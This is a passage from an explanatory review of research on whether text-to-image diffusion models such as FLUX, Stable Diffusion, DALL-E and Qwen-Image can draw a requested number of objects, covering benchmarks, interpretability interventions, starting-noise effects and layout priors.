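where $T_i$ is the number requested for picture $i$, $G_i$ is the number drawn, and $N$ is the number of pictures. Drawing five apples instead of four gives an error of 0.25, while drawing eleven instead of ten gives only 0.1. Random guesses between 1 and 20 would average 2.38.

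Another measure comes from research on children. Psychologists call a child a "two-knower" if the child can reliably produce sets of up to two things, but not three. A model passes the test for $n$ if it draws $n$ objects in at least 67% of the pictures that should have $n$, and in fewer than 50% of the pictures that should have some other number. Without the second condition, a model that drew three of everything would pass the test for three.

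| Model | Exactly right | NAE | Level | Correlation with ideal observer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX | 44% | 0.25 | Two-knower | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 41% | 0.26 | Three-knower | 0.91 |
| DALL-E 2 | 34% | 0.37 | Two-knower | 0.83 |
| DALL-E 3 | 32% | 0.47 | One-knower | 0.84 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 28% | 0.39 | One-knower | 0.77 |

None of the models can count, and none is reliable even up to four, where people can recognize the number of objects at a glance. The ideal observer described above, which is exact up to four and estimates beyond that, would be right 62% of the time over the whole range.

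The last column gives the correlation between how often each request led to each number of objects and the same frequencies for the ideal observer. Testolin and colleagues take the high correlations as a sign that the best models broadly follow the human pattern of estimation. But any model whose pictures roughly track the request will correlate with the observer, and even Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is reliable only for single objects, reaches 0.77. Stable Diffusion 3.5 also differs from the observer at nine and ten, where it never drew the right number and the observer would have been right more than a quarter of the time.

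The errors also depended on the object. Testolin and colleagues tabulated the requested and drawn numbers for each category and correlated these tables with one another. The lowest correlation between two categories was 0.69 for FLUX and 0.37 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, the model with the highest counting level. Four of the five models tended to draw too many butterflies. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and DALL-E 2 drew too few people, while DALL-E 3 drew too many. None of the five clearly tended to draw too many or too few dots.

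Some of this may come from the measurement, since the prompts were worded slightly differently across categories and a detector may separate butterflies less reliably than apples. But measurement alone seems unlikely to explain why one model draws too few people and another too many. A more likely cause is that each model has learned what pictures of a given object usually look like. Butterflies, for instance, often appear in swarms.

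In a few cases FLUX and DALL-E 2 arranged the dots in the shape of the requested digit, such as an 8, but drew the wrong number of dots. The digit in the prompt clearly influenced these pictures, but as a shape rather than a number.

Recognising a number was easier than producing one. In the same study, the 72-billion-parameter version of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL correctly counted the objects in 89% of simple pictures containing up to ten. Stable Diffusion showed a similar gap between recognising and producing pet breeds.

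### Numbers in training captions

Larger numbers may be too rare in the training data for models to learn. Testolin and colleagues searched the captions of two public datasets, with about 3 million and 400 million image–caption pairs, for a number followed by a noun. They filtered out measurements and names such as "Porsche 911", and added up the numbers within each caption, so that "3 bananas and 2 apples" counted as five. In both datasets, frequency fell with number size as a power law. If the exponent were 2, captions totalling ten would be 25 times rarer than captions totalling two. Round numbers such as 10, 20 and 30 were more common than this trend would predict.

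Rarity would cause the most errors if a model had to learn each combination of number and object separately, because captions about nine butterflies must be far rarer than captions about nine of anything. A model with a general concept of nine could learn it from captions about plates, candles and players, and then apply it to butterflies. Small numbers would still be easier because they appear more often, but the errors would vary less from one object to another than they did in these models.

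In a few captions that the researchers checked by hand, the number had nothing to do with the number of objects in the picture, which makes "seven" harder to learn than its frequency suggests. Small networks trained on simple shapes have developed a rough number sense even when larger numbers were similarly rare in their training, so rarity alone can't be the full explanation. Testolin and colleagues suggest that the visual complexity of real photographs may also make numbers harder to learn.

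### GeckoNum and later systems

The study by Testolin and colleagues covered only four kinds of object. GeckoNum, an earlier benchmark, used about 40 nouns to test whether models treat a number the same way across objects. Kajić, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models*, based it partly on the abstraction principle from developmental psychology. Under this principle, "two" means the same quantity in "two apples" and "two letters". Twelve models produced 52,721 pictures from the benchmark's prompts, and five people assessed each picture without seeing the prompt.

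DALL-E 3 drew the exact number of objects requested in 45% of cases, Midjourney v6 in 43%, Stable Diffusion 3 in 40% and Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 20%. Random guessing would give 10%. On the simplest prompts, such as "7 kangaroos", DALL-E 3's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points from one object to two, by 9 from two to three, and by 23 from three to four. A system that could recognize small numbers at a glance would show no such decline. All twelve models tended to draw too many objects, whereas merging objects would produce too few, so merging can't be the main reason for their errors in this range.

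DALL-E 3 was the best model here, but it had the largest average error in the tests by Testolin and colleagues. Those tests used different prompts and objects, and OpenAI may have changed the service in the meantime. Testolin and colleagues noticed that DALL-E did slightly worse than in their own earlier tests, and they suspect that OpenAI had reduced its computing power.

Two comparisons bear more directly on whether the models represent numbers abstractly. For numbers from one to four, ten of the twelve models were more accurate when the prompt spelled out the number ("three") than when it used a digit ("3"). Nine were more accurate with common nouns than with rare ones. If a model had a single representation of three, and its text encoder mapped both "three" and "3" to it, the spelling should matter little. The noun result is harder to interpret, because a model may also have trouble drawing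 a rare object at all.

GeckoNum also included prompts comparing the numbers of two kinds of object. Eight of the twelve models were most accurate on prompts of the form "more X than Y" and least accurate on "as many X as Y". A model with no number sense would probably show the same difference, because far more pictures satisfy "more books than cats" than "as many books as cats". The result is therefore weak evidence that the models have a sense of more and less without exact values.

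Kajić and colleagues conclude that the models don't form abstract representations of number. The effects of spelling and noun choice support this conclusion, but low exact accuracy above four doesn't, because a system that estimated numbers well would also often miss the exact count.

Newer systems have improved mostly on the smaller numbers. According to Google's report *Imagen 3* (2024), the model beat DALL-E 3 by 12 points on GeckoNum's exact-number prompts. In *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues ran the simplest prompts on several systems and counted the objects by hand. Each figure below is a rounded percentage, based on 80 pictures for numbers up to five and 40 for larger numbers. The last row gives the calculated accuracy of the ideal observer.

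| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 71 | 58 | 55 | 58 | 65 | 13 |
| FLUX.1 [pro] | 88 | 95 | 83 | 76 | 58 | 58 | 38 | 20 | 53 | 5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium + Flow-GRPO | 98 | 100 | 98 | 95 | 44 | 30 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Ideogram 2.0 | 74 | 84 | 61 | 23 | 38 | 13 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
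| SimpleAR | 43 | 21 | 16 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ideal observer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 42 | 37 | 32 | 29 | 26 |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can generate images as well as text, made no mistakes up to three and was more accurate than the ideal observer from five to nine, but its accuracy fell to 13% at ten. Neither counting nor estimation would produce this pattern. FLUX.1 [pro] also did much better with nine objects than with eight or ten. One possible reason is that nine objects fill a three-by-three grid, which a model can learn as a layout without representing the number nine. Zhao and colleagues don't report how the objects were arranged, but Wadhwa and colleagues found that asking for a grid worked best among the guided layouts they tested, though their requests went up to 100 objects.

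The result for ten also complicates the explanation based on captions, because ten appears in captions more often than the general trend predicts. Perhaps captions such as "10 dinner ideas" seldom come with pictures of ten things.

The third row looks most like subitizing, with near-perfect accuracy up to four and a sharp drop afterwards. The model in that row was further trained with Flow-GRPO, which rewards it for good pictures. If the rewards came from prompts like those in GenEval, which ask for at most four objects, the boundary at four would reflect the training range and would not be evidence of how the model represents small sets. The table doesn't show how much Flow-GRPO changed, because it has no row for the same model without this training.

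### Strengthening number words in FLUX.1

Mazur and colleagues looked for representations of number in FLUX.1[schnell] with the transcoders and attribution graphs they had used for cats and dogs. In layer 14 of the image stream, they found a feature that responds when there are many objects. It was about five times as strong for five apples as for one, but roughly equally strong for three and five. The feature therefore seems to distinguish one object from several without encoding how many there are.

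They then traced the inputs to this feature for one, three and five red apples. The three graphs were nearly identical in the image stream but differed in the text stream. With one apple, features for "single" and "one" were active. With three, the main feature was "three", with some activity from "two" and "several". With five, features for every number from two to eight were active, along with "several".

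Mazur and colleagues suggest that this blurred representation of "five" causes counting errors. The neighbouring numbers were active, but these graphs targeted the feature for many objects. FLUX.1 could have a sharper representation of five that bypasses this feature, and the graphs would not show it.

To test the idea, the researchers generated pictures from 16 prompts that asked for five objects, using five seeds per prompt. They multiplied the text-stream features for one number word by 30, and an annotator who didn't know the condition counted the objects. The means exclude five unclear pictures per condition.

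| Number word strengthened | Mean number of objects | Mean minus that number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (prompt asks for five) | 5.31 | 0.31 |
| Three | 4.33 | 1.33 |
| Four | 5.49 | 1.49 |
| Five | 6.44 | 1.44 |
| Seven | 8.05 | 1.05 |

Strengthening the features for "five" raised the mean number of objects to 6.44, and strengthening those for "four" left it almost unchanged. If these features simply set the number of objects to the one named, the mean should have stayed near five in the first case and fallen in the second. Yet a larger number word always gave more objects. Mazur and colleagues conclude that FLUX.1 robustly represents order, of more and less, but has no sharp representation of particular numbers.

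The order is fairly reliable. A vision-language model that recounted the pictures matched the annotator exactly on only 72% of them, but it was within one object on 96%, and its means differed from the annotator's by at most 0.4. The gap between "three" and "seven" is 3.72 objects, but the difference of 0.18 between "four" and no intervention is too small to interpret.

The lack of sharp values is less certain. For all four number words, the mean count was between 1.05 and 1.49 above the number itself (last column of the table). The same pattern would appear if each word pushed the picture towards roughly the right number and the strong intervention also added about one extra object. Strengthening "several" or an unrelated feature by the same amount would have measured this effect, but the experiment included neither. Sharpness also depends on how widely the counts vary. A mean of eight could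 come from pictures that nearly all contain eight objects, or from a mixture of pictures with five objects and pictures with eleven.

Another problem is that the prompt's "five" presumably activated "four" and "seven" to different degrees, so multiplying both by 30 increased them by different amounts. The word "five" also stayed in the prompt and may have pulled every result towards five. The researchers used only this multiplier, and a smaller one might have produced counts closer to the intended number.

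Even the order could arise without a sense of number. Apples generally fill more of the frame in pictures captioned "seven apples" than in pictures captioned "three apples". A model that associated larger number words with fuller pictures would also draw more objects as the influence of those words increased. Counting the objects can't distinguish this association from a representation of number, because more objects usually fill more of the frame.

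The order also appears in models other than FLUX.1[schnell] and without strong interventions. *Same Layout, Different Count* changed only the number in the prompt and kept the starting noise fixed. In all five open models it tested, for requests between two and eight, the larger request gave more objects in 80–99% of the pairs whose counts differed. This share, the same-noise order, would be 50% if a larger number in the prompt were as likely to lower the count as to raise it.

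This result also limits another explanation, that the starting noise causes the miscounts. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1[dev] on scenes with known counts and found that each starting noise favoured particular numbers of objects, often regardless of the number requested. That preference could explain why a request for five gives four objects with one starting noise and seven with another, but not why a larger request usually gives more objects with the same noise. The two findings are compatible if the noise sets an initial layout with some number of objects, and the number word raises or lowers that number without fixing the total.

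## Asking for more than ten objects

For requests below ten, a larger number in the prompt usually gives more objects from the same starting noise. Above ten, exact counts become so rare that accuracy can't show whether the number has any effect. A model that draws seventeen cups for "twenty" scores zero whether it was roughly following the prompt or would have drawn seventeen for any number.

In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Liang Yue and Eric Vance try to tell these two models apart by testing five open image models on up to 64 kinds of everyday object, asking for up to 30 objects per picture. For 3,088 of the pictures, two paid workers who couldn't see the prompts counted the objects. A third did the same if the first two disagreed, which happened for 18–50% of the pictures, depending on the study. The final counts were more consistent. When new people recounted 48 crowds, their totals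 differed from the originals by about 13% on average.

### Following a number without hitting it

If $n(c)$ is the number of objects drawn from a given starting noise when the prompt asks for $c$, the same-noise order for two requests $c<c'$ is

$$\text{order}=\Pr\big[\,n(c')>n(c)\;\big|\;n(c')\neq n(c)\,\big]$$

As before, 0.5 means no consistent direction. Below that, larger requests tend to give fewer objects. Here is an invented example:

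| Starting noise | "twelve" | "twenty" | "twenty-five" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 14 | 13 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 41 |

No picture has the right number of objects. The first noise gives three pairs, and the count rises in two of them. The second noise gives one tie, which is excluded, and two pairs in which the count rises. The count rises in four of the five remaining pairs, so the order is 0.8. The second noise produces crowded pictures for every request, but this doesn't affect the order, because only pictures from the same noise are compared.

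To decide what counts as a good order, Yue and Vance simulate a "loose estimator" that multiplies each request by a random factor:

$$n=\text{round}\left(c\,e^{sz}\right),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

With a scatter $s$ of 0.30, about two thirds of the estimator's pictures for "twenty" would contain 15 to 27 objects. With $s=0.45$, the range would be 13 to 31. The number of objects clearly increases with the number requested, but it is exactly right in only 5–7% of cases for requests from twelve to thirty. With an allowance for human counting errors, the estimator's order for requests from twelve to twenty-five is 0.72–0.80.

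Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is exactly right in 4% of cases, which is nearly the same as the loose estimator. Its order is 0.57.

Even with partial credit for near misses, a model that ignores the requested number can score better than one that loosely follows it. Suppose a model always draws sixteen objects. For requests of 12, 16, 20, 25 and 30, its relative errors are 33%, 0%, 20%, 36% and 47%, an average of 27%. The loose estimator does slightly better with the smaller scatter, averaging 25%, but worse with the larger one, averaging 38%.

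### The reach of five models

The table gives the results from people's counts. All five models drew the same sixteen kinds of object, with one starting noise for each kind. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Model | Order, 2–8 | Order, 12–25 | Exact, 12–30 | Median count for 12, 16, 20, 25, 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.1[dev] | 0.90 (0.79–0.98) | 0.47 (0.30–0.64) | 0% | 4, 8, 3.5, 2, 1.5 |
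| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.80 (0.66–0.93) | 0.57 (0.43–0.69) | 4% | 6.5, 6.5, 6, 8.5, 4.5 |
| SDXL | 0.89 (0.76–0.98) | 0.65 (0.53–0.78) | 3% | 14, 10, 14, 18, 18 |
| FLUX.2[klein] | 0.89 (0.80–0.96) | 0.73 (0.62–0.84) | 13% | 12, 15, 19, 20, 9 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.99 (0.97–1.00) | 0.78 (0.65–0.90) | 21% | 12, 12, 15.5, 16, 15 |

A model's reach is the range of requests it still follows at least loosely. Yue and Vance say the reach covers requests for 12–25 objects if the model orders those requests at least as well as the estimator with $s=0.45$. Qwen-Image and FLUX.2[klein], a small version of FLUX.2, meet this standard, while the other three models don't.

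The intervals are wide because only sixteen kinds of object were tested. Even so, FLUX.2[klein] and Qwen-Image ordered large groups of these objects better than FLUX.1[dev] and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium did. SDXL can't be distinguished from either pair. On another set of objects, chosen because a detector could recognise them easily, SDXL scored 0.78 for order on requests for 12–25 objects. How high a model can go and still keep its groups in order evidently depends on the objects as well as the model.

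Even the two best models match large requested numbers much less closely than people do. Their results correspond to scatters of 0.42 and 0.33, compared with the 0.15 that Testolin and colleagues assumed for an ideal human observer.

FLUX.2[klein] and Qwen-Image are also the two models that use a full language model as their text encoder. The encoder may not explain their better results, because these models differ from the others in many respects, including their training data. SDXL has only CLIP encoders, and it did no worse than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which also has T5.

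Requests for thirty objects cause particular trouble. In FLUX.2[klein], the median count falls from 20 objects for "twenty-five" to 9 for "thirty". In FLUX.1[dev], when one of two requests was for thirty and the resulting counts differed, the larger request produced more objects only 17% of the time. This looks more like the effect of an association between the word "thirty" and certain kinds of picture than of poor estimation, which would make the counts for thirty imprecise but not lower than those for twenty-five.

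Qwen-Image's success at twelve may also come partly from using a familiar layout. It drew the right number of objects in 63% of pictures when asked for twelve, 25% when asked for sixteen, and none when asked for thirty. About a third of its pictures for requests of twelve or more were complete grids, with the same number of objects in every row. The count was right in 37% of the grids and 13% of the other pictures. Twelve objects are easy to arrange in a grid. So are nine, which may help explain other systems' good results at that number.

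### Same layout, different count

Yue and Vance looked most closely at Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They started from a picture and changed one thing at a time, such as the number, the seed or the spelling of the number. In one test they changed "a photo of" to "a photograph of", which should not affect the count.

The most informative change concerns the starting noise. Any grid of random numbers can be split into coarse waves, which vary slowly across the picture, and fine ones. The researchers kept the waves with up to eight cycles per image from the first seed and took all the finer ones from a second seed:

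$$z_f=\mathcal F^{-1}\big[\mathbf 1[r\le f]\,F_1+\mathbf 1[r>f]\,F_2\big],\qquad f=8$$

Here $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the Fourier transforms of the two noises, $r$ is the number of cycles per image, and $\mathcal F^{-1}$ turns the result back into an ordinary noise grid. The new noise is as random as the old one but shares with it only the structure coarser than about an eighth of the picture's width. The redraw replaces 98% of the noise's variance.

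To measure how well the layout survived, they shrank each picture to a 24 by 24 grey thumbnail and correlated the thumbnails. The last two columns of the table give the typical factor by which the count changed, according to the object detector SAM 3. (The calculation adds one to every count, so that empty pictures don't break it.)

| Change | Layout correlation, large requests | Change in count for 2, 4, 8 | Change in count for 12, 20, 30 |
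| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another number | 0.70 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Another seed | 0.10 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Same number in digits | 0.76 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| "Photograph" for "photo" | not reported | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Fine noise redrawn | 0.74 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

For small requests, changing the requested number has by far the largest effect on how many objects appear, and the count moves towards the request. For large requests, changing the number affects the count about as much as changing the seed or writing "12" instead of "twelve". Across nine requests from twelve to thirty, two seeds and all 64 kinds of object, the count changed in the right direction no more often than chance (0.50, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.55).

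Redrawing the fine noise preserves the layout as well as changing the number does, but it still changes a large crowd's count about two thirds as much on a logarithmic scale. People's counts give nearly the same ratio, 0.69, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 1.20, so the exact fraction is uncertain. The evidence that fine noise affects the count at all is stronger, because the change was two and a half times the difference between two counts of the same picture.

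The layout and the count are therefore partly separate in this model. The coarse noise largely determines where the light and dark regions go, but not whether a shelf in one of those regions holds six jars or nine.

When a prompt asks for twelve to thirty objects, the number in the image depends mostly on the kind of object. Object type accounted for 66% of the variation in the logarithm of the count, the noise for 8%, and the requested number for 0.2%. Changing "twelve" to "twenty-five" with the same noise gave more desks in one example and fewer coils in another. A small part of such changes, about 16%, recurred with a second seed, but its direction differed between objects. That would fit a model that has learned different things about "twenty-five desks" and "twenty-five coils", but the estimate is rough, and a detector that consistently misreads certain objects could produce a similar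 pattern.

### A number the denoiser receives but doesn't use

One possible explanation is that the text encoder loses large numbers before they reach the denoiser. Yue and Vance tested this by training a linear readout on the pooled CLIP vector, which summarises the prompt. They left out one number word at a time and checked whether the readout put it in the right place among the others. It ordered 89% of the pairs correctly for requests from twelve to thirty, compared with 98% for small numbers. Readouts trained on the other text vectors scored 85–97%.

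This goes beyond recognising the word "twenty-five", because the readout was not trained on the word it was placing. The encoding contains something like a number line. But this is only a readout, and the same model's pictures show no sign that the denoiser uses the number line past ten.

Measurements of the denoiser's predictions suggest that the trouble begins early in generation, when changing a large number affects the prediction about as much as changing its spelling. At that stage, changing "two" to "four" altered the prediction 2.8 times as much as changing "two" to "2", but changing "twelve" to "twenty-five" altered it only 1.3 times as much as changing "twelve" to "12". For twenty and thirty, changing the spelling had a larger effect than changing the number.

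Timing doesn't explain the failure either. The researchers switched the number in the prompt for five of the 40 steps and then switched it back. Small numbers had their effect in the first ten steps. A large number changed 64% of the counts in the first five, but only 46% of those changes went in the right direction. In SDXL and FLUX.2[klein], where "twelve" and "twenty-five" do give different counts on average, the whole effect came from the early steps.

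They also tried to force Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to follow large numbers. The table shows the order from SAM 3's counts.

| Attempt | Small requests | Large requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompt | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Amplify the effect of the number word | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Change the number only in CLIP | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Change the number only in T5 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Reward training with Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 0.38 |
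| Fine-tune on counted crowds | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tune on the same crowds with shuffled counts | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Add the word "tiny" | 0.85 | 0.65 |

The rows use somewhat different requests, objects and picture sizes, so small differences between them mean little. None of the attempts produced a clear direction for large numbers. "Tiny" came closest, but it showed hardly any improvement when measured with one of the three detectors.

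Another intervention tested whether the model has a general direction for "more". At each of the first ten steps, the researchers subtracted the denoiser's prediction for "two" from its prediction for "four", and added the difference when the prompt asked for twelve. If the difference meant "more", the number of objects should have increased. At the highest strength, the median instead fell from eight objects to four. Subtracting the difference also lowered the median, to two. The difference between "four" and "two" evidently steers the model towards pictures of a few objects, and it can't be reused to increase a larger number.

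Mazur and colleagues found better results in FLUX.1[schnell], where strengthening a larger number word produced more objects. But they only requested and strengthened numbers below ten, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium also produces more objects for larger requests when the numbers are small.

The row for Flow-GRPO helps explain why the model trained this way had seemed to subitize up to four objects. Yue and Vance report that the training's rewards covered requests for two to four objects. They measured how much more often a model drew a given number of objects when the prompt asked for that number than when it asked for a different one. The training raised this difference by 32 percentage points for two to four objects and by about 2 points for ten to sixteen. Much of the boundary at four therefore comes from the range of object counts the rewards covered.

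The model was fine-tuned on 1,653 images of many objects that it had generated itself, each captioned with the correct count. Afterwards, it usually drew about twelve objects when asked for any number from twelve to twenty-five. Twelve was the most common count in its training set. When people counted the objects in its images for large requests, it was no better than the version trained on shuffled captions at drawing more objects when asked for a higher number.

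When asked for twelve, sixteen, twenty or twenty-five objects, the shuffled version drew a median of 33 to 36 each time. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium can therefore draw many objects, but it lacks a connection between a particular large number and how many objects to draw. This was only one training recipe, and a longer or better one might build that connection.

### Fixed noise and preferred counts

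Zhao and colleagues had reached a stronger conclusion about the starting noise. To make pictures with known counts, they pasted one to fifty copies of a line drawing of an animal or other object onto a plain grey background. They then fine-tuned three models, with 2.5 to 12 billion parameters, on 1,000 to 500,000 of these pictures.

No combination of model and training data got more than 23% of the counts exactly right overall. FLUX.1[dev], trained on 5,000 pictures, was right 78% of the time when asked for up to ten objects, 19% between ten and twenty, and about 3–4% above twenty. Neither more data nor a larger model helped.

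Zhao and colleagues' experiment is too narrow to support their claim that the architecture of diffusion models is to blame for counting failures. They trained only a small set of added weights, for 10,000 steps of 64 pictures each, so the model saw each of the 500,000 pictures little more than once on average. This tests whether brief fine-tuning can teach counting, not whether training a large model on accurate counts from the beginning can.

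They also found that a model trained only on pictures of elephants drew the right number of elephants 24% of the time and the right number of rabbits 22% of the time. Whatever the model learned about number was not specific to elephants, though it may still have depended on the grey background and the scattered line drawings, which were the same for both animals.

They combined each of 100 starting noises with 3,000 prompts and found that noises tend to produce certain counts. Every prompt named one of 30 kinds of object and a number from one to fifty. When prompts asked for between thirty and fifty objects, one noise tended to give 23 and another 40, and both tendencies persisted in a model trained on twenty times as many pictures. With one noise, objects also appeared in nearly the same places across prompts for different kinds of object. The researchers conclude that the noise determines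 the layout and the prompt mainly determines what fills it.

The researchers also used the model as a classifier by comparing its denoising errors for prompts with different numbers, as others had done for cats and dogs. The test had 1,000 pictures of one to fifty rabbits. The original FLUX.1[dev] picked the right number 2.5% of the time and the fine-tuned version 3.3%, compared with 2% for random guessing. The original model tended to answer about 14 for small groups and about 30 for large ones, so it distinguished small groups from large ones. The fine-tuned version was also more precise below ten.

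The method first cut the fifty numbers to twenty candidates, then scored those more thoroughly. Zhao and colleagues consider the second stage valuable because it improved the average rank of the right answer from about 20 to about 10. But if the later figure covers only pictures whose correct number survived the first stage, the extra scoring added almost nothing, because a random ordering of twenty candidates would put the right one at 10.5 on average.

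This poor result is weaker evidence against the model than it seems. The classifier adds up the error over the whole picture, but the denoiser's predictions for "29 rabbits" and "30 rabbits" differ in one small region at most. Even if the denoiser partly distinguishes the two numbers, the difference in total error might be too small to detect above the random variation.

### Supplying the count as a layout

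If the starting noise largely determines the layout, one can encode the number of objects in it. Zhao and colleagues call this a count-aware noise prior. A program picks one box for each object in the prompt and alters the noise inside the boxes. The most successful version multiplies that noise by 0.1. The model trains on this altered noise and learns to put one object in each box.

On the grey pictures, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 85.3%, and from 3.8% to 75.0% for requests above thirty. With the range extended to a hundred objects, the method raised overall accuracy from 9.2% to 53.8%. In ordinary scenes with two to six objects, another version, which adds a soft bump to the noise at the centre of each box, raised accuracy from 74.8% to 86.3%. Stronger changes to the noise gave more accurate counts but less attractive pictures.

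Yue and Vance got a similar result without retraining the model. They cut an object out of a picture made by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and arranged copies of it in a grid. They then blended 9% grid with 91% noise and had the model run the last 31 of its 40 steps with the ordinary prompt. People found the requested number of objects in 59% of the resulting pictures, compared with 4% of those made from the prompt alone.

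Describing the grid in words worked less well than supplying it as an image, and the image worked better when it was closer to the desired picture. Descriptions such as "twelve" followed by "arranged in three rows of four" gave the exact count in about 6% of pictures, as counted by SAM 3. A noised grid of plain ellipses in the object's average colour gave it in 24%, and a grid of the object itself in 52%.

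In both methods a program has already done the counting, and the denoiser only has to keep the objects apart and fill in their details, so the results don't show that the model can count. They do rule out an inability to draw twenty separate things as the reason these models fail.

The researchers also tested prompts that conflicted with the grid, and found that the object word could override it but the number word rarely did. When the grid showed one large number of objects and the prompt requested another, three models kept the grid's number in 50–64% of cases, after a correction for chance, and drew the requested number in at most 3.5%. When the prompt requested a different kind of object of similar shape, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium repainted most of the grid as that object 75% of the time.

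That test put the number word at a disadvantage, because the grid came in after the steps in which number words have most of their effect. So the researchers tried again with pictures of about eighteen objects, covered almost completely in noise. Asking for "twelve" should then have lowered the count and asking for "twenty-five" should have raised it, but both lowered it, to averages of 8 and 11 objects respectively. When the counts for the two requests differed, the larger request gave more objects 51% of the time. With a starting picture of three objects and requests for two and four, the figure was 96%.

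The two groups agree on the value of a supplied layout but disagree about what ordinary noise does. Zhao and colleagues say that it largely determines the count, while Yue and Vance find that it preserves the layout of large crowds but the count can still change.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. The first group studied FLUX.1[dev] after training it on drawings at random positions, and they suspect that such training makes a model depend more on its noise. The second group, Yue and Vance, used models as released. In the unaltered FLUX.1[dev], going from "twelve" to "twenty-five" changed the count 1.6 times as much as a new seed did, which is hard to explain if the noise fixes the count. As with small numbers, the findings are also partly compatible, since the same noise can produce 23 objects on average and still give 18 for one prompt and 27 for another. Yue and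 Vance never tested the fine-tuned model, so their result limits how far the earlier claim applies but doesn't refute it.

### NumBench

Neither of these studies covers many systems. NumBench, a benchmark by Wadhwa and colleagues, has 640,000 prompts that cover 1,600 kinds of object and counts from 1 to 100. The team tested two open models, two methods designed to control the number or position of objects, and five commercial services, but gave the commercial services only 3,200 of the prompts.

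The OpenAI pictures came from DALL-E 3, through ChatGPT, in January and February 2025, so they are not evidence about the image generation that OpenAI later built into GPT-4o. That later system did much better than others on small numbers.

The basic score is one minus the relative error, with negative results set to zero. The count it uses is the average from three detectors. A second version of the score gives uncertain detections less weight. The table shows the basic score for prompts with one kind of object. Its last row shows the score a hypothetical model would get if it always drew sixteen objects and the detectors counted them perfectly.

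| System | 1–25 | 26–50 | 51–75 | 76–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDXL | 0.602 | 0.402 | 0.250 | 0.099 |
| FLUX.2[dev] | 0.608 | 0.409 | 0.259 | 0.105 |
| Bounded Attention | 0.669 | 0.482 | 0.315 | 0.142 |
| CountGen | 0.722 | 0.520 | 0.345 | 0.160 |
| Always sixteen objects | 0.494 | 0.437 | 0.257 | 0.183 |

Above twenty-five objects, the two open models do about as well as the imaginary model that ignores the prompt's number, or worse. At 76–100, every system in the table scores lower than that model. Scores do fall steeply, but we can't tell from this decline whether the number has any influence. Yue and Vance give the same warning about scores based on relative error.

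The comparison slightly understates how well the real systems count, because detectors miss objects in dense pictures. People have trouble with these pictures too. Agreement between human counters, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.82 for requests of up to twenty-five objects to 0.33 for requests above seventy-five. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore treat everything above fifty as a stress test. Half of the prompts also contain words such as "overlapping", "merged" or "cropped", so a system that follows them produces defects that make objects hard to count.

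### Could crowding explain the missing objects?

Wadhwa and colleagues propose that objects go missing because they collide, as in their imagined picture with room for $M$ objects, where two in the same region merge. If the model places $n$ objects at random, a given region stays empty with probability $(1-1/M)^n$, so the expected number of visible objects is

$$\mathbb E[R]=M\left[1-\left(1-\frac1M\right)^{n}\right]$$

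The model may also coordinate its placements. Suppose that it puts an object into a free region with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise chooses at random. With $q=1-\lambda$, the expected number becomes

$$\mathbb E[R]=\frac Mq\left[1-\left(1-\frac qM\right)^{n}\right]$$

For a picture with 100 regions, the expected losses are as follows.

| Objects requested | Lost with random placement | Lost with half the placements coordinated |
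| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 36.6 | 21.2 |

As long as the picture is fairly empty, the loss grows with the number of pairs of objects that could collide. Tripling the number of objects therefore increases the loss about ninefold, and coordinating half the placements cuts the loss roughly in half.

The formula predicts that regular layouts should help. On the score that discounts uncertain detections, NumBench prompts that asked for grids averaged 0.45, compared with 0.32 for random arrangements and 0.31 for natural scenes. This fits the prediction, but objects in a grid are also easier for a detector to find, and grids may be familiar pictures. Wadhwa and colleagues present the collision model as a deliberately simple mechanism and don't claim that it is the only cause.

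Collisions can't explain why Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew a median of 8.5 objects when asked for twenty-five. If the picture had 100 regions, random placement would lose about three of the twenty-five. To lose sixteen or seventeen, it would need to have only about nine regions. Yet after fine-tuning with shuffled counts, the same model drew 33 to 36 objects for any request from twelve to twenty-five.

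A defender of the collision model could reply that the number of regions depends on object size, and that fine-tuning may have led the image model to draw smaller objects. Yue and Vance tested something close to this by adding "seen from far away" to the prompt. The objects shrank to about half their area, which should have made room for more. The median count rose to nine or ten, but stayed there whether the prompt asked for twelve objects or thirty.

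FLUX.1[dev] is an even clearer exception to the collision model, in which asking for more objects never lowers the expected number of visible ones. It drew a median of eight objects when asked for "sixteen" and one or two when asked for "thirty".

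## Colours, positions and the word "without"

A prompt can specify more than which objects to draw and how many. To follow "a black cat left of a white dog, without a collar", a model has to give each colour to the right animal (binding), put the animals in the right places (spatial relation), and leave out the collar even though the prompt names it (negation).

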